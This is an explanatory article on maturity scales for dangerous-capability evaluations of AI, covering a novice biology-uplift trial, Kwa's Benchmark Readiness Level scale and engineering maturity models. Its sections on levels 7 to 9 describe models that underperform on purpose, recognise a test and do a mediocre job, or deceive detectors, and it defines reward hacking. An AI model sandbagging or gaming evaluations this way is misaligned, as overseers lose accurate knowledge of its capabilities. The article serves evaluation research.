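# Maturity scales for evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

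## What a maturity scale for evaluations rates

A maturity scale for evaluations is an ordered set of levels that rates how far a method of testing AI has developed, not the model being tested. The lowest level is expert opinion with no test behind it, and the highest is a validated measurement that can support a decision. The methods rated here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests or structured assessments of whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers or guiding a beginner through making a virus. AI companies have tied safety policies to these evaluations, and governments run their own.

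In one case from biology, researchers ran an experiment and also asked a panel to forecast its results. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, studied whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) help novices with laboratory work that stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to finish the three core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% to finish with LLMs as well. In the experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave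 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and randomly assigned them to work with or without LLMs. Five of the 76 with only the internet finished the core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had LLMs (5.2%).

The panel's forecasts show little beyond what informed people believed in 2025. The virologists, who know the bench work best, had median forecasts of 30% and 40% and missed by the widest margin, though Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) took such divergence between expert groups as a reason to call even the human estimate uncertain. An earlier survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, erred in the other direction. Most of its participants did not expect an LLM to match a top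 team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The trial supports a firmer conclusion, but a narrower one than its headline numbers suggest. The panel was plainly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear that it was wrong about how much LLMs would help. Its two medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of ratios that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. So few people finished in either group that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A fair reading is that LLMs gave no large advantage on these tasks in mid-2025, but the trial does not show that LLMs fail to help novices.

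The result also changed forecasters' opinions less than one might expect. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The trial measured laboratory skill, and causing an outbreak takes more than that.

### Terms for judging a test

A threat model covers the gap between bench skill and an outbreak by stating who would cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. In Active Site's trial, the person modelled was a novice working without a teacher, and the AI took the teacher's place. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether such a person could obtain them. A threat model also determines details of the test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute reasons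 that if the concern is an inexperienced attacker, testers should ask the model questions that an inexperienced person would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers claim it measures. The troubleshooting test that o3 did so well on consists of expert-written questions in technical language, but people often read its scores as a forecast of what novices could do with the model's help. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues,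 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of those benchmarks test ordinary abilities, but *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) documents measurement failures across 210 safety benchmarks too.

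A test is reliable if it gives about the same result each time it is run on the same system. Small formatting changes can make a test less reliable. *We need a Science of Evals*, an essay from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cites a 2023 finding by the AI company Anthropic that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could change a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. Modest extra training may well remove this problem. A reliable test is not necessarily valid, since a written quiz about swimming can give the same mark every time and still not show who can swim.

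Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, by writing better prompts, training it further, giving it software tools or disabling its safeguards. In late 2023, elicitation changed which model led on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 when testers used a new way of combining sampled answers, but GPT-4 came out ahead when they took the majority vote of 32 answers from each model. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record with a prompting technique. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later use for the test.

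A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. In the trial, 68.8% of novices with LLMs and 55.3% of novices without them succeeded at growing human cells in culture, a task that biologists had thought hard to learn without a mentor. Readers would find the first figure alarming without the second for comparison.

An evaluation can rule a capability in, by showing that a model has it, or rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it. If a model breaks into a target computer without leaked answers or hints, the tester has ruled that capability in. Three weeks of failed attempts rule out very little, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or a better tool. In the same early account, the AI Security Institute conceded that its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a system as a motivated attacker would.

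### The model, the test and the auditor

A maturity scale rates the test, though people easily confuse a test's maturity with the model's capability. If an AI agent solves nine of ten hacking exercises, that score measures the agent's capability, or its capability under one set of prompts. The test's maturity depends on whether the exercises resemble real attacks, whether a second run would give the same score, and whether anyone knows how human professionals score. Both crude and mature tests can produce alarming or reassuring scores.

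Assurance is a separate question of how far an outsider can trust what a company reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies. At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system from outside, with some private information, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. A level 2 audit lasts months at least, and the auditor also reads internal documents, interviews staff and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. At level 3, the auditor has full access to the models and oversees the company continuously for years. Level 4 adds hardware checks and surprise inspections so that the auditor could detect deliberate deception by the company.

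A high assurance level does not make a test mature. An auditor who repeats a company's evaluation and gets the same numbers has confirmed that the company ran it as described, but not that it measures the right thing. Brundage and colleagues recognise this, and want auditors to choose their own measures and protect construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Their level 1 also has a limitation that concerns testing alone, because an audit at that level cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out. They also rate the maturity of auditing itself. In January 2026 they considered level 1 audits achievable and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

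### NASA's nine levels

Later maturity scales follow the pattern of NASA's Technology Readiness Levels. NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels and expanded it to nine after a 1995 white paper, according to the National Academies Press' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. The current definitions, in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, give the proof a technology needs to pass each level. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles, and the proof is a peer-reviewed publication. At level 2, they have formulated an application, which is still speculative, and at level 3 they have a proof of concept. Engineers then test components in a laboratory (4) and in a realistic environment (5), demonstrate a prototype (6), demonstrate it where it will actually operate (7), qualify the finished system for flight (8) and fly it on a successful mission (9).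 Levels 4 to 8 all require nearly the same proof, which is documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions, and they differ mostly in how closely the test resembles the mission.

These levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they give an order but not the distances between levels. Level 6 is readier than level 3, but not twice as ready, and the step from 3 to 4 may take a month and the step from 7 to 8 a decade, so averaging a 3 and a 9 to get a 6 is meaningless. Use of the levels has spread well beyond space work, but KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from a British innovation network, describes them as most useful in complex engineering projects that combine many half-developed parts.

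The highest levels of NASA's scale are hard to adapt to dangerous-capability evaluations. NASA can fly the mission, but nobody can validate a test for bioweapon assistance by letting an attack go ahead. Testers therefore use harmless stand-ins, like Active Site's, and must argue that the stand-ins are good ones. Anyone who adapts the scale needs different criteria for the highest levels. Thomas Kwa's Benchmark Readiness Level scale, a short forum proposal modeled on NASA's, uses resistance to models that underperform on purpose.

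### When a whole field matures

A 2024 essay by Apollo Research gives a simpler account, which covers the field of testing rather than a single test. It describes three phases and compares each with a period of aviation.

| Phase | Marks | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Few or no agreed practices; researchers explore procedures and define basic terms | The early 20th century, when pioneers were trying to get aircraft to fly reliably at all |
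| Maturing | Companies, academics, auditors and policymakers agree informally on norms, which are still too loose for comprehensive laws | About 1920 to 1950 |
| Mature | Formal standards, statistical confidence estimates, and settled consequences for any given result | After about 1960 |

Apollo Research judged the testing of language models for dangerous capabilities to be at an early stage of maturity. Apollo expects researchers in a mature field to know, for instance, how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers, and to back statements such as "the bad outcome is less likely than one in 10,000 under normal use".

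Readers who commented on the essay disputed the aeroplane comparison. An aircraft engineer has to show the least that a plane can do, such as fly a certain distance safely within known limits of temperature, pressure and speed. A tester of dangerous capabilities often wants to establish the most that a model could do in anyone's hands, and people use language models in settings that vary far more than a plane's flying conditions. One commenter thought evaluators should get good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly, since showing that a danger exists can be enough to change policy. The essay's writers replied that they wanted better science both for showing danger and for ruling it out, and that people will take clean test results as evidence of safety whatever caveats come with them. They are probably right about how people will treat the results, but that doesn't show that anyone can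 establish an upper limit for a language model the way engineers establish one for metal fatigue.

The commenter also objected that Apollo's phases depend largely on agreement, such as norms, standards and readiness for law. The commenter held that standards follow from knowledge, and that the sign of knowledge is prediction, such as saying in advance which tasks the next model will manage. Governments act on biologists' findings even though biologists can offer few strict bounds. Apollo's essay does discuss how well results on current systems predict future ones, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. It still matters for ratings, because a committee can standardise a poor test, and a scale that rewards agreement would then rate the test higher even though it was no more valid than before.

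Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, put more weight on knowledge. They ask for theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent readings, and results that hold outside the test. They say most evaluations fall short on the last of these, noting that as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. They also call for institutions, and credit the US drug and road safety agencies with making thorough testing possible. Finally, they want evaluators to revise what they measure as well as how they measure it. Early thermometers disagreed, which forced their makers to look for a reliable liquid, and calibrating them changed what scientists understood temperature to be. Car safety first meant improving drivers, then protecting a car's occupants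 in a crash, and eventually, in Europe, protecting pedestrians too.

That history does not fit well on a scale of successive levels. NASA's levels are based on the assumption that the mission stays the same while evidence accumulates. With thermometers and cars, the evidence changed the target, and a method must be validated again when its target changes. AI testers also have to deal with models that keep changing. The newest model in Active Site's trial came out in August 2025, and a better one may give novices help that the trial could not have found. The usefulness of a maturity scale for these evaluations depends on whether more and better data advance a method through fixed stages.

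## The Benchmark Readiness Level scale, level by level

Thomas Kwa's Benchmark Readiness Level (BRL) scale appears to be the only maturity scale written specifically for tests of AI's dangerous properties. Kwa is an engineer at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a main author of its March 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Benchmark Readiness Level* is a comment he posted on the LessWrong forum, probably in late March or April 2025, judging by its place among his other comments. It has a paragraph, a table and a list of properties to rate. Kwa wrote that the definitions "could look something like this" and ended by asking "Is this doomed?" The forum's page *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies* shows no reply to the comment, but it may omit some replies.

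Kwa proposes to rank "safety-relevant properties", but his definitions describe how well people can measure each property. A rating for cyber offence therefore describes the available tests of hacking skill. His list includes both capabilities, such as persuasion, and propensities (what a model tends to do), such as reward hacking, where a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

He also rates more than benchmarks in the narrow sense. In a request for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring performance, including the test conditions as well as the tasks. One of Kwa's examples is the general-knowledge test MMLU "with fine-tuning", meaning that the model is trained further before or during the test. That training is a test condition, so the same questions could be rated at a different level without it.

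| Level | Condition in Kwa's draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has defined why the property matters, in theory, for existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) |
| 2 | Someone has operationalised the property, for today's leading models and for superintelligence |
| 3 | Researchers have observed the behaviour, or all its parts, in artificial settings; first measurements exist but may have large flaws |
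| 4 | A benchmark exists but may measure different core skills from the ideal measure |
| 5 | The benchmark measures roughly the right thing, has a superhuman range, and has a documented and reproducible method; doubts about validity may remain |
| 6 | The benchmark has high validity, a strongly superhuman range, results for many leading models, coverage of all sub-capabilities and portable software; people have tried to break its validity |
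| 7 | Testers have checked validity extensively against downstream properties, and made reasonable attempts to detect models that manipulate their scores |
| 8 | No definition |
| 9 | The benchmark has high validity for real-world settings and stays accurate even for superintelligences that may deceive |

### Levels 1 to 4: from a worry to a benchmark

A property reaches level 1 when someone gives an argument that connects it to catastrophe. Kwa's example is adversarial competence, which presumably means skill at beating opponents who fight back. A threat model justifies the rating if the harm depends on the property, but not if the harm could happen just as easily without it. Raters may disagree about what counts as "defined", because one may accept a sentence in a forum post and another may want every step of the threat model written out.

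Level 2 requires operationalising a property, which means stating what an observer would look for and count. Kwa's examples of such properties are misaligned goals and the speedup that AI gives to AI research and development (R&D). A property moves from level 1 to level 2 when two researchers can apply its definition separately to the same behaviour and get the same result. The definition must also work for superintelligence. This is a demanding requirement so early, because a measure that compares AI with human workers may lose its meaning once humans no longer do the work.

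Level 3 requires a demonstration, but the words "or all parts" mean a model could qualify by carrying out each step of an attack separately, even if nobody had seen it complete the whole sequence. This is sensible for behaviour too dangerous to stage in full, but joining the steps may be the hard part. A rater should refuse promotion if a step is missing or if the behaviour appeared only because the testers scripted it. Since Kwa allows "large methodological flaws", a lenient rater could accept almost any measurement.

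At level 4, a benchmark exists. Kwa's example is Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If testers still judge each case as they go, there is no benchmark yet. Kwa sets no limit on how far the tasks may differ from the ideal measure. Written questions about laboratory work could therefore count as a level 4 test of whether AI helps novices in the lab, and on a literal reading, a school biology exam could too.

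### Levels 5 and 6: "roughly" and "high validity"

Kwa's example for level 5 is software ability, measured by "HCAST++". The plus signs suggest an improved version of HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. METR reports results on these tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. Around the same time, Kwa called the tasks fairly representative of well-defined software work that needs little background knowledge and no graphical interface. He guessed that horizons on most other software tasks would be within a factor of about ten of the horizon on these.

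Whether a factor of ten counts as "roughly" depends on the use. That error would be too large for someone deciding whether a model can do a week's work unsupervised. A forecaster might tolerate it, because at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a tenfold error is about two years of progress. A benchmark can also rank models correctly and still mislead about how far apart they are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that the choice and weighting of tasks can stretch one part of the scale and compress another, so ten points gained early may reflect a different amount of progress from ten points gained later.

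A test has a superhuman range if it could still separate two models that were both better than the best people. HCAST lacked this range. In April 2025 Kwa wrote that METR could no longer use it to measure horizons of 16 hours, which models would reach in about a year if the recent pace continued. Nine months after METR's paper, he added in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a running thread of his notes, that the benchmark was beginning to saturate (models scored too high for it to separate them well) and that METR lacked tasks longer than two hours.

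Writing harder tasks creates its own problems. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the old design for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that expert humans can do in several hours. Epoch considers this design obsolete and advises test makers to give up at least one of these features. If they drop the requirement that experts can do the tasks, they lose the human baseline and may struggle to check the answers. A rater who insists on both a superhuman range and a human baseline may therefore find that no benchmark passes.

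To justify Level 6, a benchmark's makers would need to show results for many leading models, supply software that other people can run, list sub-capabilities with tasks for each, and let outsiders look for ways to score well without the skill. If the outsiders find a shortcut, the benchmark fails. Raters can easily disagree about which sub-capabilities belong on the list. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, and a rater could treat collaboration either as part of software ability or as a separate skill. Yu and colleagues recommend mapping what benchmarks can and cannot measure, which would at least let raters argue about the same gaps. Level 6 also sets no numerical threshold for "high validity" or "many frontier models."

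### Levels 7 to 9: models that hide what they can do

For level 7, testers compare scores with results outside the test, such as whether the models that score highest on software tasks also speed up real projects the most. If scores rise but the projects go no faster, the benchmark should stay at level 6. Testers must also check for deliberate underperformance. In Kwa's example, they fine-tune the model on MMLU, because further training on the subject should bring out correct answers that the model could already give but withheld.

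MMLU is an odd example of level 7, because it does not clearly meet level 5. Its range is superhuman in breadth, since no single person knows all the subjects it covers, but it cannot separate two models that both answer nearly everything correctly. Kwa may have meant only to illustrate the check for hidden knowledge. If so, a benchmark can meet the condition for a high level without meeting those for the levels below it, and a rater needs to know whether to assign the highest level whose condition is met or the highest level for which all the lower conditions are met too.

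What counts as a "reasonable" attempt at detection also changes with the model, and a check that satisfied raters for older models could be too weak for newer ones that reason at length before answering. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours that testers had little to fear from a model that could do only limited thinking before it answered. But one that first writes 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning might recognise a METR test from a description on the internet and decide to do a mediocre job.

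Kwa gives no definition for level 8, so nobody can award it. At level 9 the benchmark must "ensure accuracy" even for deceptive superintelligences, which nobody can yet test. On Kwa's forum thread, a commenter asked about interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and the question also applies here. The commenter asked whether reaching a given level requires only a method that catches deceptive models, or also justified confidence, above 80%, that the method does so. Researchers can practise on models that they have deliberately trained to deceive. The commenter replied that this justifies confidence only if there is a theoretical reason to think the practice models cover the ways a model might deceive, and that researchers are likely to overlook the same kinds of deception when building both the detector and the practice models. That objection seems right, so a long record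 of successful detection would not be enough for level 9.

### More data, better data or an argument

Some of these conditions call for more data, some for better data, and some for an argument that data cannot replace. Kwa's remarks on measuring very reliable performance include all three. He estimates that METR would need about 300 tasks in each band of task length to find the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. The share of those tasks that are broken or wrongly scored would have to be far below 1%. Otherwise every model might score no higher than 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. Adding more tasks with the same error rate would not help. The tasks would also have to be diverse enough to include whatever makes a model fail in actual use. Somebody has to argue that they are, because the results cannot show how a model would do on a kind of task that nobody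 thought to include.

Kwa does not sort his levels this way, but his conditions fall out as follows.

| Level | More data | Better data | An argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | Why the property matters for existential risk |
| 2 | | | What would count as observing it |
| 3 | First observations | | That the observed parts add up to the behaviour |
| 4 | Enough scored tasks to make a benchmark | | |
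| 5 | | Tasks beyond expert level | That the tasks resemble the skill in question |
| 6 | Results for many models | Results that survive attempts to break the test | That the tasks cover every sub-capability |
| 7 | | Outcomes outside the test; scores after fine-tuning | That a model could not have hidden its ability from these checks |
| 9 | | Performance in real-world settings | That accuracy would hold for a deceptive superintelligence |

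Level 4 is the only level a method can reach through more data alone. Kwa requires documentation and portable software at levels 5 and 6, but these are engineering work and fit none of the columns. On this sorting, the first two levels depend on arguments, the middle levels depend on data, and every defined level from 5 upward again requires an argument, so the scale does not follow the amount of data.

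METR's experience shows that adding tasks does little to correct a systematic error. The group spent more than $150,000 on human baselines for a suite of about 170 tasks. More tasks do improve precision: Kwa calculated that using only 32 of them would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. Random errors in the human times hardly matter, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, not baselines. Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR consistently misjudges how long those tasks take people, it could also misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Adding more tasks with the same kind of estimate would then narrow the error bars around a wrong answer.

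Kwa puts more faith in data, at least about elicitation. If some models gained tenfold from a better elicitation method while others gained nothing, testers could not say how much an undiscovered method might add. Kwa writes that nobody knows whether gains vary this much, and that finding out is "just a matter of data collection". Testers can measure the variation by trying many methods on many models, but to extend the result to methods that nobody has invented, they must assume that future methods will resemble past ones.

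### An illustration: how much AI speeds up AI research

Kwa placed AI R&D speedup at level 2. The level-by-level example below uses evidence available by early 2026, and its ratings above level 2 are not his.

Level 1 is easy to grant. Kwa uses a growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson and assumes that AI already doubles the pace of research at the most advanced company, and that each doubling of AI capabilities comes 1.6 times faster than the one before. Under these assumptions, the company's supply of software-engineering labour, including AI's work, would grow nearly a thousandfold in 12 months. A commenter objected that the calculator Kwa used starts from fully automated research, which had not happened. The objection weakens the forecast, but the speedup would still matter.

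At level 2, it is unclear how to define the property. One could ask how much faster people do the work they used to do, or how long their current work would have taken without AI. A commenter gave the example of a tool that generates software tests. He used to write about 50 such tests a month, in 2% of his working time, and could now produce a million. Writing a million by hand would have taken him 400 months, yet he put his productivity gain at about 2%, because he had never needed that many. Kwa replied that METR knew of the problem, which economists also face when they choose between last year's shopping basket and this year's to measure inflation. A strict rater would hold the property at level 1 until researchers settle on a definition, but Kwa rated it higher.

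Measurements of the kind level 3 allows already exist. One of Kwa's colleagues had GPT-5 estimate how long his completed tasks would have taken an unassisted person, and the estimates implied that he worked more than 30 times faster on some days. After further analysis, the figure for METR's most-assisted employee was closer to ten on the best days. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, employees' estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These figures are guesses by people and models, but they concern real work, whereas Kwa's definition of level 3 mentions only artificial settings. The scale places rigour before realism, but these measurements are realistic and not yet rigorous.

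METR's time horizon can serve as the level 4 benchmark because it exists and measures something related to speedup, though not speedup itself. Kwa says that to convert time horizon into speedup, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, which would require detailed logs or screen recordings. Without that conversion, a rater should not assign level 5, even though one of level 7's checks against the outside world is already possible. A commenter reasoned that if AI had greatly accelerated research, METR's time horizons should be growing faster than before, unless the months needed to train new models were hiding the effect.

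A series of uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who do not, would settle the matter. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Kwa that a measured trend in coding uplift would probably make time horizons obsolete, but that the group could manage only small polls of AI company staff. An uplift study is not a benchmark, though. Nobody can package its participants as portable software or cheaply repeat it on many frontier models, so it would fail Kwa's level 6 even if its results were sound. Active Site's trial would fail for the same reasons. Weidinger and colleagues see validity problems in the static benchmarks that the field commonly uses, but Kwa's scale presupposes a benchmark from level 4 upward, so it cannot easily rate the alternatives.

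### Who rates, and whether a level can be lost

*Benchmark Readiness Level* contains no procedure for choosing raters or settling their disagreements. In the only ratings so far, a METR engineer placed METR's own task suite one level above Cybench. Few people know the suite better, so he may well be right, but a company rating the tests behind its own safety policy would have a stronger motive to rate them generously. Two raters who interpret the word "roughly" differently could report the lower level, report both, or write down what evidence would change their minds.

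Kwa also does not say whether a benchmark can move down. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two. A benchmark can stop meeting some of Kwa's conditions even sooner. Level 6 requires results for many frontier models, so a benchmark that nobody reruns will stop meeting that condition when the next models come out, even if nobody has found a fault in it. A rater could then lower it to level 5, or leave it at level 6 and add a date and the models it covered.

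## Choosing a single ladder or several separate ratings

A single ladder such as Kwa's suits methods that gain their qualities in a fixed order, but tests of dangerous capabilities often gain them in different orders. METR's speedup figures, for example, were realistic before they were rigorous. The rater still has to pick one level, and a reader who sees only that level cannot tell which qualities the test lacks.

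A profile avoids this by rating each quality separately, such as the realism of the tasks or the testers' effort at elicitation, so anyone who wants to improve the test can see where to start. But a profile is harder to act on. With a single ladder, a safety policy can require "level 5 or above", and a manager can sort fifty tests by level. Two profiles may have no clear ranking, because each test is better on a different quality. Busy readers also tend to combine the ratings into one number, and their verdict on a test can then depend on how they combine them.

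### Six ratings for a computer simulation

Engineers use simulations to judge how a nuclear weapon or an underground waste store would behave in conditions nobody can test. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed rating six elements of such work separately.

| Element | What raters look at |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much detail of the real object the simulation includes |
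| Physics and material model fidelity | Whether the equations rest on physics or on tuning, and how far the intended use lies from the data behind them |
| Code verification | Whether the software solves the equations correctly |
| Solution verification | How large the numerical errors and human mistakes are in the results |
| Model validation | How closely the results match experiments, and how relevant those experiments are |
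| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Whether analysts found the plausible sources of uncertainty and traced their effects |

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the team relies on personal judgement, with little or no assessment of accuracy. Level 1 requires some informal assessment and some review by colleagues. At level 2, part of the assessment is formal and outsiders have reviewed some of it. At level 3, the assessment is formal and independent outsiders have reviewed essentially everything. Because each step up requires both more rigorous work and more independent reviewers, no level quite fits an element that a team has studied rigorously but shown only to colleagues.

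Work on reactors and nuclear waste had shown that the other elements matter as well as the physics, so Oberkampf and colleagues rejected the claim, which they had heard from engineers, that a simulation with better physics must predict better. They had also heard engineers claim that a trusted scientist's simulations needed no further proof, and replied that a few gifted people cannot do a large analysis alone. They had tried earlier scales, including NASA's, and found the ratings hard to interpret, mainly because it was unclear whether they described the process or its results.

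Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, criticise the model from the standpoint of reactor safety. They think that defining its levels with descriptive statements can lead to inconsistent criteria, and they object that it does not explicitly discuss whether data from a small experiment apply to a full-sized plant. The second objection is a little harsh, since the validation element includes the relevance of the experiments. But that element also covers two other considerations, so a middling rating could mean that the experiments were precise but not relevant, or relevant but imprecise. A profile of separate ratings therefore still loses some information, and how much it loses depends on which dimensions are chosen.

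The six ratings also depend on expert judgement. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) calls the model an expert elicitation tool, meaning a structured way to draw out what experts think. Six separate judgements are still easier to challenge than a single overall verdict.

### Maturity and adequacy

Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish maturity from adequacy, which is whether a method is good enough for a particular decision. Their levels describe the work behind a simulation, not whether its predictions are accurate enough or whether the simulated weapon or reactor meets its requirements. A team could earn a 3 on every element and establish that its predictions are off by up to 20%, but an engineer who needs them within 5% still couldn't use the simulation.

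The word "validated" often blurs the difference. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, the US Department of Defense uses it to mean that someone has assessed a model's accuracy, defined its intended use and found the accuracy sufficient for that use. The department also lets analysts compare the model with other computer codes or with expert opinion, whereas two American engineering societies accept only comparisons with experimental measurements. To interpret a claim that an AI evaluation is "validated", readers therefore need to know what its makers compared it with and what purpose they found it good enough for.

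One way to connect the two ideas is to set a target for each element. Sandia National Laboratories, where Oberkampf and colleagues worked, describes setting target levels for the intended application and comparing them with the levels achieved, so that managers know where to focus effort. Lin and Dinh explain why targets should differ. A rough simulation is enough if a reactor can withstand far greater loads than an accident would produce, but the simulation has to be much better if the loads may exceed what the reactor can bear. Similarly, in dangerous-capability evaluations, a crude test may be enough for a model that cannot write a working program, but not for one that nearly completes a realistic attack.

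Lin and Dinh define adequacy by the scenario, the simulation's predictive capability in that scenario, and the strength of belief in that capability, expressed as a probability. A rater using this approach might give a 70% chance that elicitation deserves at least a 2, rather than simply assigning it a 2. Raters could then show how much they disagree. The probabilities would still come largely from expert knowledge, so the added precision could be false.

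### A ladder built from flaws

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) keeps a single ladder but defines its levels by the flaws remaining in an assessment. It covers quantitative risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how likely a plant or aircraft is to cause a serious accident. People who turn AI test results into estimates of harm face many of the same problems.

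| Level | What is wrong | Flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | The report leaves out sources, scope, methods or results, so nobody can check the work | 12 |
| Two: invalid | The flaws create far more uncertainty than the assessment set out to measure | 36 |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | The flaws may distort the result but probably do not dominate it | 22 |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people disagree, and existing knowledge cannot settle the matter | 8 |
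| Ω: ideal | Nothing; no real assessment can reach this level | 0 |

An assessment stays at the lowest level at which it has any flaw. For example, an otherwise excellent analysis is at Level One if it never describes the boundary of the system. The levels are in this order because reviewers cannot judge whether an analyst used a method correctly until they know which method it was.

The three researchers drew the flaws from academic criticism, standards, published peer reviews and their own experience. They tested the list against nine peer reviews of real assessments, on subjects that included reactor safety, the space shuttle and gluten in food, and added any reported error that was missing. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, and the researchers had seen the other two themselves. This is good evidence that the flaws are real, but weaker evidence that the list is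 complete, because the researchers had extended it to cover those same nine reviews.

The order of the levels has less support, and Rae and colleagues call the model a hypothesis. In the gluten review, one reviewer found mainly Level One flaws and another mainly Level Four flaws. Rae and colleagues think that fixing the Level One flaws would probably make the Level Four comments irrelevant. Even if they are right, two reviewers of the same assessment could have placed it near opposite ends of the ladder.

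They built the ladder because they doubt that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. They reject its strongest defence, that the final number is accurate enough to guide decisions. In several exercises, teams estimated the likelihood of the same accident from the same data, and their answers often differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes a million. Experience rarely corrects such errors. If analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without one is almost no evidence of whether they are right.

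A weaker defence is that the numbers improve safety more than cheaper methods would, but Rae and colleagues found no scientific test of this. They think the work plausibly does some good, but that alone would hardly justify such an expensive technique. They still believe a well-done assessment probably helps engineers, so they want a way to recognise a bad one. The most extreme figure they had seen was a failure probability of 1 in 10<sup>72</sup>, which an analyst had reached by assuming twelve bolts would fail independently.

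Rae and colleagues' ladder rates a single assessment, whereas Kwa's describes how well people can measure a property at all. An evaluator needs both kinds of judgement, because a team can run a well-developed test badly or forget to record which version of the model it used. Rae and colleagues also tie the level to how widely an assessment can safely be used. Nobody can safely use an assessment with too little documentation. A skilled engineer who knows an assessment's flaws can allow for them in one particular decision, but an assessment meant for a wide audience and many purposes needs a higher level.

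### Caps and gates for AI systems

Two designs from 2026 rate AI systems rather than tests, but a scale for tests could borrow their rules. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, use language models to give a written description of an AI project a readiness level from 1 to 9. One model places the project on a ladder that runs from theory to monitored long-term operation, based on the most realistic setting in which it has worked. Six others each look for gaps in one dimension: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the algorithm. Each of the six returns a cap of 9 (no gap), 6 or 4, depending on severity. Ordinary software then takes the lowest number:

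level = min(ladder level, six caps, regulatory cap)

The regulatory cap is 7 for a project in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. As a last step, a language model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues ran the system on ten theses from one institution. A thesis on detecting tomatoes reached level 5 on the ladder, but the panel gave it a 4 because its text stated that the real validation data were unbalanced between classes. A single language model with all the rules in one prompt missed that passage and gave the thesis a 5. The panel was a little stricter than the single model, lowering two of the ten, but the study had no expert ratings to show whether it was more accurate.

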